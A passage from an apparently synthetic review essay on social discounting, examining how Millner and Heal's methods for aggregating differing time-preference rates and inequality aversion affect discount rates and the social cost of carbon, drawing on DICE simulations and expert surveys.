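δ̂ = 1 / Σ(wᵢ/δᵢ),

the weighted harmonic mean of the members' rates.

The committee can instead vote on consumption for the present moment. Members propose levels, and the committee adopts the one that beats every other in a majority vote. Each member takes into account how later committees will vote. Millner and Heal prove that the outcome is the plan the median member would choose alone. Jackson and Yariv found circular majorities when voters chose between whole streams of consumption. This procedure avoids them because each vote settles a single number.

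Suppose a committee has three members, with δs of 0.5%, 1% and 3%. If the weights are proportional to δ, as Millner and Heal prefer, the weighted harmonic mean equals the ordinary average, 1.5%. If the committee votes, the rate is 1%, and the members at 0.5% and 1% prefer the vote. A majority prefers voting whatever the weights, because each member likes a plan less the further its rate is above or below their own.

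Voting can also do better by the averaging committee's own standard. If a committee could choose one rate for itself and all its successors, it would choose a lower rate than the one it acts on, because it would benefit from later committees' restraint, which it cannot actually impose. Voting raises group welfare if the median rate lies between these two rates. With logarithmic utility and weights proportional to δ, the median must be above the unweighted harmonic mean and below the ordinary average. Most groups in which a few members have very high rates meet this condition.

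The three-member committee meets it with weights proportional to δ, but not with equal weights:

| Weights | Rate when averaging | Rate the committee would choose for all committees | Rate when voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to δ | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Equal | 0.9% | 0.65% | 1% |

With equal weights, voting moves the rate further from the one the committee would choose, so group welfare falls. A majority still prefers the vote, but this time it consists of the members at 1% and 3%. So the welfare case for voting depends on giving the member at 3% two thirds of the total weight, which is hard to defend if δ is a moral opinion. When η is above 1, the result also depends on the return on the asset. In Millner and Heal's calculations from a survey of economists, voting does better when returns are low.

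### Commitment and honesty

The committees all judge a single consumption stream that their members share. In their 2014 working paper, Millner and Heal compared similar methods for a group that divides consumption among its members. They call efficient sharing "Economics". Under "Politics", each member gets a fixed share and the group votes on the total. If the group can commit to a plan and knows everyone's δ, every member prefers Economics.

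Without commitment, both methods are inefficient. Economics divides each year's consumption well but spends too fast, while Politics sets total consumption as the median member would but divides it badly. In 2013, Heal and Millner expected that a planner who cannot commit would also divide consumption badly within each period, but in the working paper's model the planner divides it well. With η = 1 and weights proportional to δ, a majority prefers Politics if the average δ is above the median.

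Members may also lie about their δ. Under efficient sharing with equal weights, patient members never get less than impatient ones, so everyone gains by claiming to be as patient as possible. Millner and Heal find the only weights that remove this incentive to lie when the group can commit. In their model, these weights are equivalent to splitting the asset equally and letting each member spend their share at their own pace, as the time-consistent planner does for the twins.

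If the group cannot commit and does not know its members' rates, it has to give everyone an equal share of consumption under either method. A majority then always prefers Politics, but with η = 1 and weights proportional to δ, Economics always gives higher group welfare. Voting does have a practical advantage for committees. The member at 0.5% could pull the average down from 1.5% to about 1.4% by claiming a δ of 0.1%, but the same lie would not change the median.

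### Counting the preferences of later generations

In the approaches discussed so far, each generation considers only its own members' opinions. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, also count the preferences of people not yet born. Millner and Heal explain in their review that this allows a planner to be both time consistent and time invariant. The planner discounts at one constant rate and must prefer one future to another whenever every member of every present and future generation does. This is weaker than requiring the planner to follow the unanimous view of the people now alive.

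A planner who meets this condition has to be patient. People alive today care about consumption in year 100, but so do the people alive in year 50 and in year 100 itself. Giving weight to all these generations makes later dates more important, so the planner discounts more slowly than the individuals do. If everyone has the same utility function, the planner can give most of the weight to impatient people, and the planner's δ only has to be below the highest individual rate. If the utility functions differ enough that none is a weighted sum of the others, the planner's own utility function has to include everyone's in fixed proportions at every date. The planner then cannot phase out the weight on patient people, so the planner's δ must be below the lowest individual rate.

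The planner is then more patient than anyone, and may reject a plan that every living person supports. The result also sets only an upper limit on δ, and that limit depends heavily on whether people's utility functions differ. In a society of people with Stern's and Nordhaus's rates, the planner's δ has to be below 0.1% if they disagree even slightly about η, but only below 1.5% if they agree.

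## Simulations and surveys: what the methods do to the numbers

To turn these methods into numbers, an analyst needs a list of opinions, a forecast of growth and a model of the harm carbon does. Heal and Millner first combined the three in their 2014 climate paper, which used only two opinions. Later calculations used a survey of economists.

### Stern, Nordhaus and a compromise

The 2014 paper uses DICE, Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. In DICE, production emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming reduces output. To find the social cost of carbon, an analyst adds a ton of emissions to a run of the model, records how much consumption falls in each later year, and sums the discounted losses.

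The US Environmental Protection Agency had recently made estimates of this kind. Heal and Millner copied its version of DICE, including its five scenarios for the world economy and its random sample of values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon. They changed only the discounting. The agency had discounted goods at constant rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%, whereas Heal and Millner calculated the rate as ρ = δ + ηg, using the growth in the model. They tried Stern's δ of 0.1%, Nordhaus's 1.5%, and the efficient-sharing rate δ*(t) for a population split equally between the two. In each case they varied η from 1 to 3.

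At every value of η, the compromise produces a social cost of carbon between the other two, because δ*(t) is always between 0.1% and 1.5%, so harm at any future date gets a weight between Stern's and Nordhaus's. With η = 2, for example, the compromise gives welfare a century away 51% of the weight of welfare today, compared with 90% for Stern and 22% for Nordhaus. Averaging the two rates would also give a figure in between (45%). The simulation therefore shows that the method is easy to apply, but gives no reason to prefer it to other compromises.

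A higher η lowers the social cost of carbon at any δ, because it makes the growth term larger and so reduces the present value of distant damage. But even at η = 3, Stern's δ gives a social cost of carbon 74% higher than Nordhaus's does. People who agree about inequality, growth and the climate can therefore still disagree a lot about the social cost of carbon because of δ alone.

The simulation has only two opinions, held by equal numbers of people, so it cannot show how the method treats minorities or extreme views. It also uses only DICE, while the agency averaged DICE with two other models, one of which gives higher estimates and the other lower. Consumption in the simulation follows the agency's scenarios whatever the discount rate, although a society that adopted Stern's δ would probably save more and emit less.

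The American government has since largely stopped using its official figure. It was $42 a ton under Obama and less than $5 in Trump's first term, according to the reporter Lisa Friedman, and $190 under Biden, according to Chemnick (2025) in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. In May 2025, Clark (2025), then the White House's acting regulatory chief, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* to consider greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it. Any estimate of their cost must follow guidance from 2003, which recommends discount rates of 3% and 7%. The 2023 guidance had used 2%, and the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative says in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that the change sets policy back by 20 years. Clark counted the choice of discount rate among the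 uncertainties that make such estimates misleading. His position is close to giving up, the first response in Millner and Heal's review. Other governments still set rates for long-term projects, and Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, list Britain, France, the Netherlands and Norway among those that have asked experts for advice. But Britain's 3.5% comes from a single value for each of δ, η and g, and the American rates come from market returns, so neither country combines different ethical opinions in its rates.

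### What the experts recommended

Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on social discounting. They asked each to imagine advising an international organization on projects that affect several generations. Respondents gave long-term figures for growth, δ, η and the risk-free interest rate, and said how much weight the organization should give to ethics versus expected market returns. They also recommended an overall discount rate and gave the range of rates they would accept.

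The most common answer for δ was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. Drupp and colleagues therefore could not confirm a claim by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that there is a broad consensus for a δ at or near zero. Opinions on η also varied widely. Jaakkola and Millner (2022), in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, sorted 173 pairs of answers into ten clusters of similar views. The cluster averages range from 0.4 to 4.7 for η and from 0.2% to 7.5% for δ.

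These differences have enormous effects over a century. Millner and Heal compare one respondent who chose zero for both δ and η with another who chose 6% for δ and 4 for η. If growth is 2% a year, the first should discount goods at 0% and the second at 14%. A payment of $1,000,000 in 100 years is then worth $1,000,000 today to the first and $2 to the second.

The experts disagreed much less about the overall rate. Their median recommendation was 2%. More than three quarters would accept that rate, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Nobody recommended more than 10%, so the respondent with a δ of 6% and an η of 4 either expected growth well below 2% or did not use the formula.

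Many other experts did not use the formula δ + ηg either. When Drupp and colleagues calculated it from each expert's own answers, the results often differed widely from the rates that the same experts recommended. In their comments, experts gave reasons to depart from the formula, such as uncertainty about growth, the rising relative value of goods that markets do not trade, and a duty to leave later generations no worse off. Some also wanted the decision to be more participatory, which fits Heal and Millner's proposal well. But the gap between the formula and the recommended rates is a problem for them, because a planner who combines the experts' values of δ and η assumes that every expert judges the future in a way that many of them do not accept.

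Millner and Heal also use the survey to compare committees that average with committees that vote. With logarithmic utility and weights proportional to δ, averaging committees act on the mean δ, 1.1%, while voting committees act on the median, 0.5%. They report that the survey data meet the condition under which voting gives higher group welfare than averaging.

Weights proportional to δ give no weight to anyone who answered zero, which was the most common answer. An analyst could treat zero as a small positive number such as 0.1%, but that respondent would still get only a fifteenth of the weight of someone who answered 1.5%. Either way, impartialists have almost no influence on the discount rate for the near future.

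### How growth decides whose values count

A seemingly simpler method is to combine the overall rates that experts recommend, as Martin Weitzman did in 2001. He had asked more than 2,000 economists what real interest rate to use for climate policy, and their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. He averaged the discount factors those rates implied, which produces a rate that falls over time.

An overall rate depends on a growth forecast as well as a moral view. One economist who answered 4% might have assumed a δ of 0, an η of 2 and growth of 2%. Another might have assumed a δ of 1%, an η of 1 and growth of 3%. They give the same answer but disagree about both ethics and the future. If both expected growth of 2%, the first would still answer 4%, but the second would answer 3%.

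Mark Freeman and Ben Groom argued in 2015 that how the answers should be combined depends on why the experts disagree. If experts are forecasting the same quantity and make independent errors, averaging many forecasts cancels much of the error. That leaves little uncertainty, and so little reason for the discount rate to fall over time. If they disagree about ethics, asking more experts does not reduce the disagreement. Millner notes in *Non-paternalistic social discounting* that the data in both studies mix the two kinds of disagreement.

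Heal and Millner avoid this mixture by combining only people's values. They take growth from DICE in the 2014 paper and assume a constant growth rate in the review. But when people differ over η, the growth forecast affects whose values count.

To see why, suppose that everyone judges the same stream of consumption, and the planner adds up their valuations with weights wᵢ. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, the planner values one more unit in year t at

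Σwᵢe^(−(δᵢ+ηᵢg)t).

Each person's term shrinks at their own social discount rate, δᵢ + ηᵢg. Eventually, the term that shrinks most slowly is much larger than all the others. The group's long-run rate is therefore the lowest value of δᵢ + ηᵢg, which need not belong to the person with the lowest δ.

Take an impartialist with a δ of 0 and an η of 2, and a second person with a δ of 1.5% and an η of 1:

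| Growth | Impartialist's rate | Second person's rate | Long-run rate for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 1.5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2% | 4% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The impartialist's values determine how the pair treats the far future if growth is 1%, but the second person's do if growth is 2%. The impartialist is more averse to inequality and so sees less reason to help descendants who will be much richer. This switch could not happen in the 2014 simulation, where everyone had the same η, so the person with the lowest δ always had the lowest overall rate.

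The problem remains when growth is uncertain. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 2% permanently, the planner averages over both possibilities. The term that shrinks most slowly is the impartialist's in the low-growth case, so the long-run discount rate is 2%. People who disagree about economic forecasts may therefore also be disagreeing about whose ethical views determine the discount rate for the far future.

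Millner and Heal start from the same weighted sum in their 2021 working paper, but replace it with a formula that averages the δs and the ηs separately. The formula is correct if everyone has the same δ or everyone has the same η. When both differ, it no longer pairs each person's δ with their own η. For the pair in the table, this is equivalent to adding two imaginary people, one with a δ of 0 and an η of 1, and the other with a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2.

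The first of these imaginary people has a lower overall rate than either real person. At 2% growth, the impartialist values $1,000,000 in a century at about $18,000 today, and the second person values it at about $30,000. With equal weights, the original sum gives about $24,000. The separate averages give about $47,000, more than either person's figure. They also make the long-run rate fall to 2% instead of 3.5%. Millner and Heal state the correct limit for the long-run rate, the lowest value of δᵢ + ηᵢg, but it follows from their original sum, not from the separate averages.

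The working paper uses the separate averages to calculate discount rates from the survey. How much this distorts the results depends on whether experts with a low δ tend to have a high or a low η. If they tend to have a high η, like the impartialist in the example, the calculated rates are too low.

### Planners who might change their minds

All of these methods need someone to choose the weights. In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, Millner (2020) does without a planner who combines everyone's views. Each person keeps their own view but accepts that they may later hold a different one, and values the future partly as their later self would.

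With two views, a planner who now holds view 1 judges the future by

V₁ = U₁(c) + β₁[kV₁′ + (1 − k)V₂′].

Here β₁ = e^(−δ₁) is the planner's discount factor for one year, k is the chance of still holding view 1 next year, and V₁′ and V₂′ are next year's valuations under the two views. A planner who holds view 2 uses the same formula with the views swapped. If k = 1, planners never expect to change their minds and the model reduces to ordinary discounted utilitarianism.

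The two planners still disagree about next year almost as much as before. But each planner now cares about consumption in year 100 only through the valuations of year 1, which depend on those of year 2, and so on for a hundred steps. Each step mixes the two views a little more, so after enough steps a planner's initial view hardly matters, and both planners' weights on future welfare shrink by the same proportion each year.

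Suppose that k is 97.5% for the impartialist and the second person in the table, so that each changes view about once in 40 years on average. In the long run they then agree on a pure rate of time preference of about 0.64%. If they were equally likely to hold either view next year, the rate would be about 0.75%. As the chance of a change disappears, it approaches the lower of their two rates, which is zero. Efficient sharing leads to the lowest δ in the group, but in this model the long-run δ is normally a mixture.

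The long-run η, by contrast, is the lowest in the group if consumption grows. With 2% growth, the pair's long-run discount rate for goods is therefore about 2.6%, although the impartialist alone would use 4% and the second person 3.5%. This resembles the result of averaging δ and η separately, but here it is justified because a planner may hold the impartialist's low δ for most of a century and then adopt the second person's low η. A person with that combination could therefore exist in the model.

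In their review, Millner and Heal consider planners who hold the views in the expert survey. If planners have a 2.5% chance of changing their view each year, the range of recommended discount rates narrows substantially at medium and long horizons. It stays wide for the next few years, when each planner's present view still dominates.

Jaakkola and Millner applied the idea to climate policy. They put a planner from each of the ten clusters in charge of a version of DICE and let the planner choose how much to save and how far to cut emissions. They also replaced the model's climate equations with a simpler rule, supported by recent climate science, that warming is proportional to total emissions so far. Planners who change their views are more likely to move to a cluster with many respondents than to one with few.

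| Yearly chance of changing view | Range of the social cost of carbon (2010 dollars a ton) |
|---|---|
| 0 | $3 to $459 |
| 2.5% | $27 to $126 |
| 10% | $46 to $96 |

The range shrinks by a factor of 4.6 when planners change their minds about once in 40 years. Much of this reduction comes from a single cluster, with a δ of 0.4% and an η of 0.4, whose figure starts at $459. That cluster is the fourth largest, so it is more than a few outliers. When Jaakkola and Millner leave out the most extreme 10% of the sample, the range narrows proportionally even more, from $13–459 to $68–126.

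The planners still disagree somewhat because the social cost of carbon includes damage in the next few decades, when their discount rates still differ. Doubt can also create disagreement. If two planners with different values of δ and η happen to agree on the social cost of carbon, allowing each a little doubt can make their figures differ. A single planner's figure can also rise and then fall as doubt increases. With a little doubt, the planner with a δ of 0.2% and an η of 1.8 expects to become less averse to inequality, which raises the social cost of carbon. With more doubt, the higher δs of other planners count for more and lower it again.

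Jaakkola and Millner describe a 2.5% chance of changing view each year, or one change every 40 years on average, as only mild doubt. But at that rate, a planner has a 92% chance of changing view at least once in a century. The assumption is therefore mild for next year's budget but strong for the distant future, where it produces most of the agreement. The views that planners can change to also come from the survey, so the long-run rate still depends on whose opinions the analyst collected. Jaakkola and Millner found much the same pattern when planners were more likely to move to a similar view, but that does not show who should be surveyed.

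A committed impartialist could also refuse the first step, because someone who thinks a positive δ is a moral mistake may expect to make that mistake one day without giving it any weight now. In his earlier draft, Millner justified nearly the same equations as a refusal to impose one's opinions on other experts. The impartialist could object to that as well, because taking other people's moral views seriously does not require treating them as partly right. Millner's model reduces disagreement among people who doubt their own views, but it gives people without such doubts little reason to compromise.
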